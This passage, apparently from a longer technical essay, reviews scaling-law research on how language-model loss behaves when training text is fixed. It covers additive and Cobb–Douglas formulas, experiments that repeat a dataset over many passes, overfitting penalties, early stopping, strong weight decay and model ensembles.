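In the additive formula, adding parameters reduces only the size term. The data term shrinks only with more tokens, so it stays constant when data is fixed, however many parameters a developer adds.

Economists would call the two inputs complements. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, define a model's quality as

$$q = \frac{1}{L-E} = \frac{1}{A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}}$$

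In the example, quality starts at 5.7, and with the text fixed it can't rise above 11.8.

The elasticity of substitution explains the ceiling. The number of tokens that can replace one parameter without changing the loss is the ratio of the two marginal products. When *α* = *β*, this ratio is

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial N}{\partial L/\partial D} = \frac{A}{B}\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

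The elasticity is the percentage change in *D*/*N* that goes with a 1% change in this ratio, so it equals 1/(1 + *α*). It is about 0.74 for the corrected exponents, and Hao and Merrill get 0.76 from the original ones. In a function of this kind, an elasticity below 1 means the scarce input caps output. The field whose harvest approached 200 without reaching it has *α* = 1 and an elasticity of ½.

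A Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs, has an elasticity of exactly 1. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) describes it as the standard choice for long-term economic analysis and forecasting, partly because it is convenient. A Cobb–Douglas version of the loss formula would be

$$L = E + \frac{K'}{N^{a}D^{b}}$$

where *K*′, *a* and *b* are positive constants. Returns to each input diminish here too, but the loss approaches *E* as the model grows, however little text there is. Suppose this function has the same loss and the same marginal products as the additive one at the starting point of the example. Multiplying the parameters by 100 then lowers the loss to 1.894, about what balanced scaling achieves under the additive formula.

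The balanced law is itself a Cobb–Douglas function if someone applies it to runs that aren't balanced. Written out, it is

$$L = E + K(6ND)^{-\kappa}$$

Under this law, loss depends only on the product of *N* and *D*, so a trillion parameters trained on a billion tokens would do as well as a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. This law and the additive formula predict identical losses for balanced runs, so we can't tell from balanced runs which of them holds when the text stops growing.

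Hao and Merrill make the opposite simplification. In their model of a profit-seeking developer, quality is the smaller of two amounts, one set by parameters and the other by tokens, so the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. If text is fixed, the developer trains the largest model that the text can support. Cheaper hardware then lowers spending on training, because the same run costs less. With equal exponents, twice the text would justify four times the spending. The additive formula still allows some gain from a model that is too large for its text.

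### How well the formulas fit when data is scarce

The floor is partly an assumption. The earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues has a different shape:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Its fitted constants are *α<sub>N</sub>* = 0.076, *α<sub>D</sub>* = 0.103, *N<sub>c</sub>* = 6.4 × 10¹³ and *D<sub>c</sub>* = 1.8 × 10¹³. As the model grows on fixed data, the loss approaches a limit of (*D<sub>c</sub>*/*D*)<sup>0.103</sup>. Halving this limit would take more than 800 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues chose a formula with such a limit because they did not expect any model trained on a finite dataset to approach the best possible loss.

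Their measurements did support the choice. On small subsets of the text, the loss stopped improving as the models grew. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, which had about 20 million tokens. But the researchers did not tune regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) for each dataset size, and they warned that better regularisation could change the results.

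The additive formula has less support where text is scarce. The five runs that *Chinchilla Scaling* leaves out had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and nobody has established why. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the worked example has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. If it behaved like those five runs, its loss would be higher than 1.921.

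*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested the additive form more directly. Under that form, an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount however much text there is. Estimates from Farseer, an existing set of 404 runs, showed instead that an extra parameter generally helps more when there is more text. The additive formula's errors reached several percent for the most unbalanced runs. Errors that large are a serious problem for the worked example, where the two losses at a hundred times the compute differ by only 1.3%.

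Their own formula combines the earlier two:

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

With *k* = 1, this is the additive formula. The best-fitting *k* was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer's main set of runs and on 134 new ones. For the largest held-out models in the new set, the new formula reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also finds that the effects of size and data don't fully separate, and that the new formula better predicts a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, *k* was much closer to 1, and the new formula did no better than the additive one.

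The new formula also has a floor, at (*B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> + *E*, but the data don't show how far this lies above the irreducible loss. When Videau and colleagues replaced the additive formula with their own, the estimate of *E* fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on the new runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. A lower *k* makes the curve flatten more slowly, so the formula can fit the flattening with a smaller *E*. None of the runs was large enough to show which formula is right.

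Measuring the value of an infinitely large model in balanced compute avoids this problem, because the result depends on neither *k* nor *E*. The multiple of 56 came from the corrected additive fit. The same calculation gives about 93 with the exponents for Farseer (0.32 and 0.39) and about 6 with those for the new runs (0.73 and 0.63). All three fits imply a limit to how much a larger model can help when the text is fixed, but their estimates of that limit differ by up to a factor of 15. The exponents from the two Meta fits have standard deviations of about 0.01, so noise within each fit is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Differences in the text, the architecture and the training settings might explain it.

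All of these formulas assume that a larger model never does worse. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object that a network with far more parameters than examples can overfit, learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Their formula has a best model size for each amount of data, and past that size the loss rises even with unlimited compute. They saw this pattern in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the best size for 60,000 images was about 250,000 parameters. If large language models behave the same way, their loss would be higher than the floor in the table once they grew past the best size.

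### Where the 2020 compute trend had to break

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends contradicted each other at large scale. Loss fell with compute as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup> if developers put most new compute into model size, so that the number of tokens read in a single pass grew only as about *C*<sup>0.26</sup>. But the lowest loss achievable with *D* tokens fell as *D*<sup>−0.095</sup>, which at that rate of data growth is only about *C*<sup>−0.03</sup>. The compute trend would therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the data allowed.

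The data limit starts below the compute curve but falls more slowly, so the two must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute curve predicts a lower loss than the data allows. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day.) They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants printed in the paper give a crossing at about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days, because the result is very sensitive to small changes in the exponents.

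So the best-known compute curve was published with a calculation of where it would fail because data grew too slowly. The paper also suggested, more speculatively, that the crossing may mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

If data grows as *C*<sup>0.5</sup>, as in the 2022 result, the 2020 data limit falls as *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>, almost as fast as the compute curve, and the crossing moves to a compute level too high to matter. The additive formula has no crossing, because its size and data terms shrink together under balanced scaling. The crossing therefore depended on the advice about dividing compute and can't measure a property of language itself. The corrected estimate of *E*, 1.82, happens to be close to 1.7, but it comes from different text and a different vocabulary.

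*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives two reasons why the earlier advice favoured model size. First, Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate sets how far each step changes the parameters, and training usually works best if the rate has dropped to a low value by the end. Measurements taken partway through a long schedule therefore understated how well models could do with less data. Second, most of the 2020 models were very small, and the best way to divide compute seems to shift slightly with scale. Later studies, which Videau and colleagues review, traced the disagreement to how the 2020 paper counted parameters and the last layer's compute, and to its warm-up and optimiser settings.

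Under the new advice, the compute curve no longer had to break at a particular budget, but following it required much more text. In the worked example, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 86 trillion tokens. Under the 2020 rule, the same ten-thousandfold increase in compute would have required about 11 trillion.

### Two theories of the plateau

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) accounts for the floor with geometry, treating the data as points on a smooth surface with *d* dimensions. A trained model predicts well close to its training examples and less well in the gaps between them. With *D* examples, the typical gap is proportional to *D*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, and the loss falls as a power of the gap. Halving the gaps takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. This would explain why the exponents in scaling laws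 are so small.

Additional parameters let the model divide the surface into finer regions when examples are plentiful, but they can't shrink the gaps between examples when data is scarce. The loss then approaches a limit that depends on the data. In deep networks, the remaining distance to that limit is inversely proportional to the network's width, or roughly to √*N*. In the additive fit it shrinks more slowly, as *N*<sup>−0.35</sup>. Multiplying the parameters by 100 would therefore leave a tenth of the distance rather than a fifth. If the theory holds for language models with scarce text, they would approach their limit faster than the table suggests.

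Bahri and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in standard networks. The link between the exponent and the number of dimensions was clear in data they generated themselves, but less clear in standard datasets.

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) began by measuring how the variation in a set of photographs and a set of Wikipedia articles divides among independent directions. A few directions accounted for much of it, and the rest was spread over a long tail in which the *i*-th direction had a variance proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+*α*)</sup>. Roughly speaking, each new example lets a model learn about one more direction, and the model needs one more feature to represent it. Once a model has more features than examples, the extra features have nothing to represent.

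Their mathematical model is simple enough to solve. With well-chosen regularisation, its loss is approximately proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}\right)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of features, *D* the number of examples and *M* the total number of directions in the data, which is larger than both. Suppose *N* equals *D* and *M* is very large. Making the model infinitely large then changes 2/*D* to 1/*D* inside the bracket, which is exactly what doubling both *N* and *D* would do. In this model, unlimited size on fixed data is therefore worth only a fourfold increase in *N* × *D*, close to the lowest of the estimates from real language models.

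Maloney and colleagues also find that overfitting depends on regularisation. Without it, the loss rises to a peak where *N* is close to *D* and then falls again. With the best regularisation, the loss falls steadily towards the plateau, so in their model the harm that Bryant and Liu describe is avoidable.

Neither theory gives a floor for real language models. Maloney and colleagues use random features that stay the same throughout training, whereas a language model learns its features from the text. They also solve for the best solution directly, as if compute were unlimited, so their result can't show what extra passes over the text would achieve. The argument for a plateau is strong when the features are fixed, but a training method that learns better features from the same text might plateau at a lower loss.

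## Experiments that repeat a fixed dataset

Several research groups have measured the effect of training a model on the same text more than once. Their cleanest experiments change only the number of passes and keep the model, the text and the training method the same, so compute rises in proportion. These experiments are about the closest equivalent in machine learning to adding workers to a single field.

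Researchers can compare a training run that repeats its data with two baselines. If a model reads 10 billion tokens four times, comparing it with the same model after one pass shows how much the extra compute helped while the text stayed fixed. Comparing it with a model that read 40 billion different tokens once, using the same compute, shows how much the shortage of text raised the loss. The classical law concerns the first comparison, but the best-known result about repetition comes from the second.

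### Effective data and its ceiling

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, including repeats. At equal compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with a loss 0.5% higher when it read 44 billion tokens four times than when it read 178 billion tokens once.

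To describe longer runs, they estimated effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes the idea as a geometric sum. Let *U* be the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of extra passes after the first, and suppose each pass is worth a fraction *δ* less than the one before. The effective data is then

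$$D' = U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots + (1-\delta)^R\right]$$

The terms after the first add up to *R*\*[1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>*R*</sup>], where *R*\* = (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. When *δ* is small, (1 − *δ*)<sup>*R*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>, which gives the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

They estimated *R*\* at about 15.4, which means each pass is worth roughly 6% less than the one before. The table applies this to 100 billion unique tokens.

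| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 85% |
| 8 | 800 billion | 663 billion | 66% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 39% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 8% |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 0.2% |

As *R* grows, the exponential term vanishes and effective data approaches an upper limit of *U*(1 + *R*\*), here 1.64 trillion tokens. Going from 40 passes to 100 takes two and a half times the compute and adds the equivalent of 120 billion fresh tokens.

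If this ceiling were right, repetition would still delay the flattening considerably. In the earlier example with a trillion tokens, a single pass had a data-limited floor of 1.902, which balanced scaling would reach with about 60 times the starting budget. Replacing a trillion tokens with 16.4 trillion lowers the floor to 1.848, which balanced scaling would need nearly 19,000 times the starting budget to reach. This estimate is rough because it takes *R*\* from one set of runs and the other constants from another.

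In this formula an extra pass can be worth almost nothing, but it can't do harm. Real runs are less forgiving.

### How more training can make predictions worse

During the first pass, each passage is new to the model, so predicting it well depends on patterns it shares with earlier passages. Those patterns usually help with unseen text too. From the second pass on, the model can also overfit, lowering its loss on a passage by storing details of that passage.

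Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase half the time in ordinary text, and "coffee" follows it the other half. The best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.69. The fixed dataset happens to contain the phrase four times, three times with "tea" and once with "coffee". Repeated training pushes the probability of "tea" towards 0.75. The loss on the training text falls to 0.56, but on new text it rises to 0.84.

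After more passes, the model may tell the four passages apart by their surrounding words and predict each ending with near certainty. If a new passage resembles one of them, the model might give one word a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. It will still be wrong half the time, and its average loss is now 2.31. Because the loss is logarithmic, a confident mistake raises it far more than a confident correct prediction lowers it.

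The same passes also teach the model patterns that carry over to unseen text. At first these gains outweigh the harm, but they shrink with each pass while the stored accidents accumulate, so eventually the loss on unseen text starts to rise. The marginal product of compute is then negative, as it would be in the wheat table if a seventh worker damaged the crop, whereas the sixth merely added nothing. At that point even a developer with free computers has a reason to stop training, which diminishing returns alone would never provide.

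### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, rebuilt the formula so that the loss it predicts can rise. They trained models on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The runs that repeated data covered 25 million to 500 million parameters, 50 million to 800 million unique tokens and up to 16 passes. The team kept the learning rate and batch size fixed but repeated the study at several strengths of weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls the parameters towards zero. The figures below are for the standard strength unless stated otherwise.

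They first fitted the additive formula to single-pass runs and used it to predict the repeated runs as though every token were fresh. The actual losses were higher, and the shortfall grew with model size and with the number of passes. So they counted every repeated token at full value and added a separate penalty. In its simplest form the law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

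with *P* about 0.023. A more flexible version makes the penalty proportional to *R*<sup>1.68</sup>, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The next table works out that version for 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, a combination within their experiments. The irreducible loss and the size term contribute 2.49 in every row.

| Passes | Compute (FLOP) | Data term | Penalty | Loss |
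| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

The loss is lowest at about eight passes. Doubling compute from there leaves the model worse than it was after four.

The simple penalty, with one fitted constant, accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, and the flexible one for 99%, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. The formula's best-fitting *R*\* on these runs was about 7.8, half the 2023 value of 15.4, which would put the ceiling for 100 billion tokens at about 880 billion. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formula to Muennighoff's runs, including some omitted from the original analysis, *R*\* was 24 and the ceiling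 almost 2.5 trillion. Forecasts that use 15.4 therefore rely on a number that depends heavily on which runs were included in the fit. The penalty also fitted Muennighoff's runs better than the formula did, accounting for 94% of the variation against 84%.

### Spending the extra compute differently

A developer could also spend the extra compute on a larger model that makes fewer passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace's team traces the disagreement to the constants in the underlying formula, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs rather than fitted to its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among single-pass runs, which repeat no data, and refitting them raised this to 99%.

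The bad fit mattered because the 2023 law also assumes that parameters lose value once a model is too big for its text. With the borrowed constants, a model could never be worth more than about six times the best size for its unique tokens. With the refitted constants, this limit was too high to have any effect, and the 2023 law also recommended larger models.

Lovelace and colleagues went on to train the models that each law recommended. With 500 million unique tokens, they got these perplexities:

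| Law that chose the model | With 10¹⁹ FLOP | With 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive, all tokens treated as fresh | 18.95 (390 million parameters, 8 passes) | 20.44 (700 million, 10 passes) |
| Effective data | 18.65 (550 million, 6 passes) | 19.34 (950 million, 7 passes) |
| Repetition penalty | 18.48 (700 million, 5 passes) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3 passes) |

A developer who followed either of the first two laws got a worse model from twice the compute. Following the third law with the same compute produced a better model, so at this budget the negative return came from how the developer used the compute.

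At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the split given by the penalty law was 5 billion parameters and two passes, and perplexity went back up to 18.16. With 250 million unique tokens, perplexity also rose, from 22.91 to 23.13, when compute doubled to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team trained two configurations twice, and the results differed by only 0.01 and 0.04 between runs, so these rises are probably real. A different split might still have avoided them, because the law was extrapolating to models ten times larger than any in its runs on repeated data. Making weight decay ten times stronger removed both rises.

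### Model size and the turning point

Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the turning point in the most detail in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained eight model sizes, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same billion tokens of web text. They used a separate run for each number of passes, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that length. Loss turned upward within 32 passes for the five largest models. The last column of the table applies the 6*ND* rule to their results.

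| Parameters | Passes at lowest loss | Compute at that point (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |

A model 16 times as large could use less than four times as much compute before its loss began to rise. The two largest models were worse after 32 passes than after one. The three smallest showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes.

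Chai and Xiong also trained 140 repeated runs in which the model size, the number of passes and the total reading all varied, along with matching runs on fresh text. They measured loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Compared with fresh text at equal compute, the extra loss from repetition was about

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\left(\frac{R\,N}{U}\right)^{1.07}$$

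where *N* includes the parameters that encode the vocabulary. What matters is the number of extra passes relative to the unique tokens per parameter.

This explains why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another about larger models. *N*/*U* rises when the model grows but the text stays fixed, so repetition adds more loss, whereas the ratio hardly changes if the text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The 2023 finding about four passes is also consistent with the formula. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter over four passes has five unique tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte.

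They measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh ones. For models that read up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average at four or five passes. For models that read 300 tokens per parameter, this happened at about ten passes, so a single decay constant like 15.4 can't describe both.

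An effective-data formula can't describe the worst runs, because it never predicts a higher loss than a single pass would have given, however little the repeats are worth. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 did worse.

Their fitted curves also imply that the best way to use extra compute is to increase both passes and parameters, each roughly as the square root of compute, up to a limit. With a billion unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Within the range they studied, more compute than that raised the predicted loss however it was split. On fresh text, their best ratio was about 25 tokens per parameter, so a balanced single pass over a billion tokens would use a 40-million-parameter model and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The most compute that could usefully be spent was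 therefore about 40 times that of a balanced single pass, or 43 times with half a billion unique tokens.

This finite amount of compute is the closest result in these studies to an answer about fixed data. The limit is specific to the training method used, which had no weight decay. It also excludes models that processed fewer than five tokens per parameter during training, where Lovelace and colleagues found further gains from larger models and fewer passes over the data.

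### Stopping at the lowest point

Nobody has to use a model from the rising part of the curve. Under early stopping, the developer checks the loss on held-out text during training and keeps the version with the lowest value. If *L*(*C*) is the loss after compute *C*, the loss of the model they keep is

$$L_{\text{stop}}(C) = \min_{C' \le C} L(C')$$

This curve falls to the minimum and then stays flat, so the marginal product of compute drops to zero instead of going negative. Sraffa's lone worker applies the same remedy by leaving part of the field idle. In the 250-million-parameter example, a developer with enough compute for 16 passes would keep a model from about the eighth pass, with a loss near 3.21, and waste the remaining compute.

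As in the 2020 experiments, a model saved partway through a long learning-rate schedule is usually worse than one from a run planned to end at that point. Chai and Xiong warn that comparing such intermediate models can lead researchers to rank training methods incorrectly.

Bryant and Liu built early stopping into their scaling law, whose best model size for a given dataset came up earlier. They identify three faults in the 2022 formula outside single-pass training. As the text shrinks to nothing, the predicted loss goes to infinity, although even a model that guesses evenly among all tokens has a finite loss. The formula also has no overfitting, and it uses one symbol, *D*, for both unique text and total reading. Their replacement is

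$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, *D* is the total number of tokens processed, and *U* is the number of unique tokens. The three parts of *h* account for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The exponent *δ* is unrelated to the decay rate above. When *h* is small, the fraction is close to *h* and the law looks like the 2022 formula with an extra term.

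Bryant and Liu fitted the lowest loss reached during each run, so the overfitting term doesn't contain the number of passes, and more passes never raise the predicted loss. Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end of training, and in their law more passes can raise it. Both laws can be right about the same run because they predict different losses.

With unlimited passes, the middle term of *h* disappears. A larger model then shrinks the first term and raises the last, and the two effects balance at

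$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha a\,U^{\delta}}{\gamma c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

The loss at this size is the data-limited floor under their law.

They tested the law on simple networks that classify handwritten digits, deeper networks for photographs, networks that predict fluid flow, and small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) trained on children's stories. They also refitted it to five published sets of language-model runs. Each time, they held back either roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute or the group with the most unique data, and predicted the results of those runs from the rest. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, including both tests on Muennighoff's runs.

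In one of the two failures, they used the law to predict their own largest-compute story-model runs from runs that used less compute. The typical error was 0.18 in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 0.08 for the effective-data formula. This failure matters because the test was a small version of the forecasting problem, in which a language model trains on repeated text with more compute than before. Muennighoff's was the only one of the five published sets with repeated text, so the evidence that the law works for language models on a fixed dataset comes largely from that one set.

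### When only the minimum counts

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, went further and modelled only the minimum of the curve. Dense retrieval is a search method in which a model turns each query and document into a list of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers best match the query's. Labelled examples are scarce, so developers routinely train on the same ones dozens of times.

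Researchers took pretrained BERT models, an older family of language models, and trained them further on 5,000 to 320,000 unique pairs of queries and documents. They tested 35 combinations of model size and amount of data, and continued every run past its minimum loss until the model overfitted. For one model, they also varied the learning rate 16-fold. This changed how quickly the model reached its minimum loss, but moved that minimum by only about 0.02 on average. Changing the amount of data moved it by 0.66. The minimum therefore seems to depend much more on the model and the data than on the learning rate.

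The lowest loss followed a simple product:

$$L_{\min} = \frac{100.28}{N^{0.16}\,U^{0.21}}$$

This law fitted better than an additive formula, with an average error of 0.035 against 0.076. Under it, a model trained on half the examples can reach the same loss if it has about 2.5 times the parameters. The law is a Cobb–Douglas function with no irreducible loss, so fixed data would not set a minimum loss.

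The result doesn't carry over easily to pretraining. *U* counts only the labelled pairs, but every BERT model had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and the larger ones probably brought in more knowledge from it. The experiments also covered a limited range of sizes, over which a slow approach to a floor can look like a power law. They do show that, in Fu and Zhan's kind of fixed-data training, larger models can keep improving results after extra passes have stopped helping.

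### Small models and borrowed settings

The repeated runs are tiny by current standards. Chai and Xiong's largest model had 2 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B had about 38 tokens per parameter. If Chai and Xiong's formula held for a model the size of Llama, training on its 15.6 trillion tokens four times would give a loss only about 0.001 bits per byte higher than training on 62 trillion fresh ones. This extrapolates to a model far larger than any in their experiments, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of text per parameter could repeat it a few times with little harm. Repetition would become a problem later, as the model grew and the amount of text stayed fixed.

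Most of these results come from English web pages. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their study on a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value, *P* changed by only 5%. Other kinds of text can give different results. Chai and Xiong trained a small model on seven sources separately, and after 16 passes the loss on computer code had risen well above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. The order of repetition also matters. Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

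The training settings are a bigger concern, because researchers mostly inherited them from single-pass training. In one of Chai and Xiong's tests, a 59-million-parameter model processed 3.2 billion tokens under each of two optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters. When all the text was fresh, Muon reached a lower loss than the older AdamW, 1.11 against 1.15. When the model read a smaller dataset 32 times, Muon's loss was higher, 1.87 against 1.76, so a developer who chose it on fresh text would have chosen wrongly for repeated text. The strong weight decay that removed the rises in perplexity also cut *P* by about 70%, a much larger change than switching to the educational text made. Much of the harm measured in these experiments therefore depends on the training method. The classical law holds that method fixed, but a developer short of text can change it.

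## Experiments that fix the data and change the training method

If another training method gets a lower loss from the same text, the floor seen in the repetition experiments was at least partly due to the method. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by holding the unique data fixed, removing the limit on compute and looking for the method that reaches the lowest loss.

### Much stronger weight decay

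Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. They started from a standard recipe with the usual weight decay of 0.1, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each model size. The loss still rose after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

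They then also tuned weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters during training. Training on patterns that occur in many passages keeps restoring the parameters that encode them. It restores those that encode the details of a single passage less often, so these details tend to fade. They changed one setting at a time until no change helped.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
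| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. With *N* in billions, the fitted curve is

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

When the team used the smallest model's best weight decay for all sizes instead of tuning each size separately, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew.

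The largest model had 140 times the parameters that balanced scaling would give for 200 million tokens and trained on them for eight passes, which took about 1,100 times the compute of a balanced single pass. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, which used no weight decay, extra compute stopped helping at about 40 times that baseline.

The new curve also flattens quickly. Its exponent is near 1, so doubling the number of parameters halves the remaining gap between the loss and its estimated limit. With the exponent of 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the gap takes about seven times the parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is already within 0.04 of the estimated limit, so a larger model would improve little under this recipe.

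### Averaging several models

A developer can also spend compute on training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and read the text in different orders.

In the earlier example, "tea" and "coffee" were equally likely, but an overfitted model gave one of them a probability of 0.99, and its average loss was 2.31. Suppose a second overfitted model gives the other word 0.99. Averaging the two models' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.69. The mistakes cancel because they are opposite, so averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that both models make.

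Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of models with 300 million parameters each. As they added models, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of models. Three models together had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimate for a single infinitely large model. The best training settings for a large ensemble differed from those for a single model. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each model overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27. Training the models separately seems important, because ten models trained jointly beat a single model by only 0.02 in early tests.

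Finally, the team trained ensembles of up to five models at each of four model sizes and, for each size, extrapolated to infinitely many models. They then extrapolated those four estimates to infinite model size, which gave 3.17.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recipe, best size | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
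| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | Measured |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as data by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much to match the infinitely large model and 5.17 times as much to match the joint limit. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

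They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens to see whether the gain would last. Suppose the old and new methods have losses of *E* + *A*<sub>1</sub>/*D*<sup>*α*</sup> and *E* + *A*<sub>2</sub>/*D*<sup>*α*</sup>, and the old method needs *D*′ tokens to match the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The amount of text cancels out, so the gain would be the same at any scale. The fits gave similar values for *α* (0.23 to 0.24) and *E* (1.89 to 1.96). But each fit had only four points, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 10,000 times as much text as the largest of those points.

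### How far to trust an asymptote

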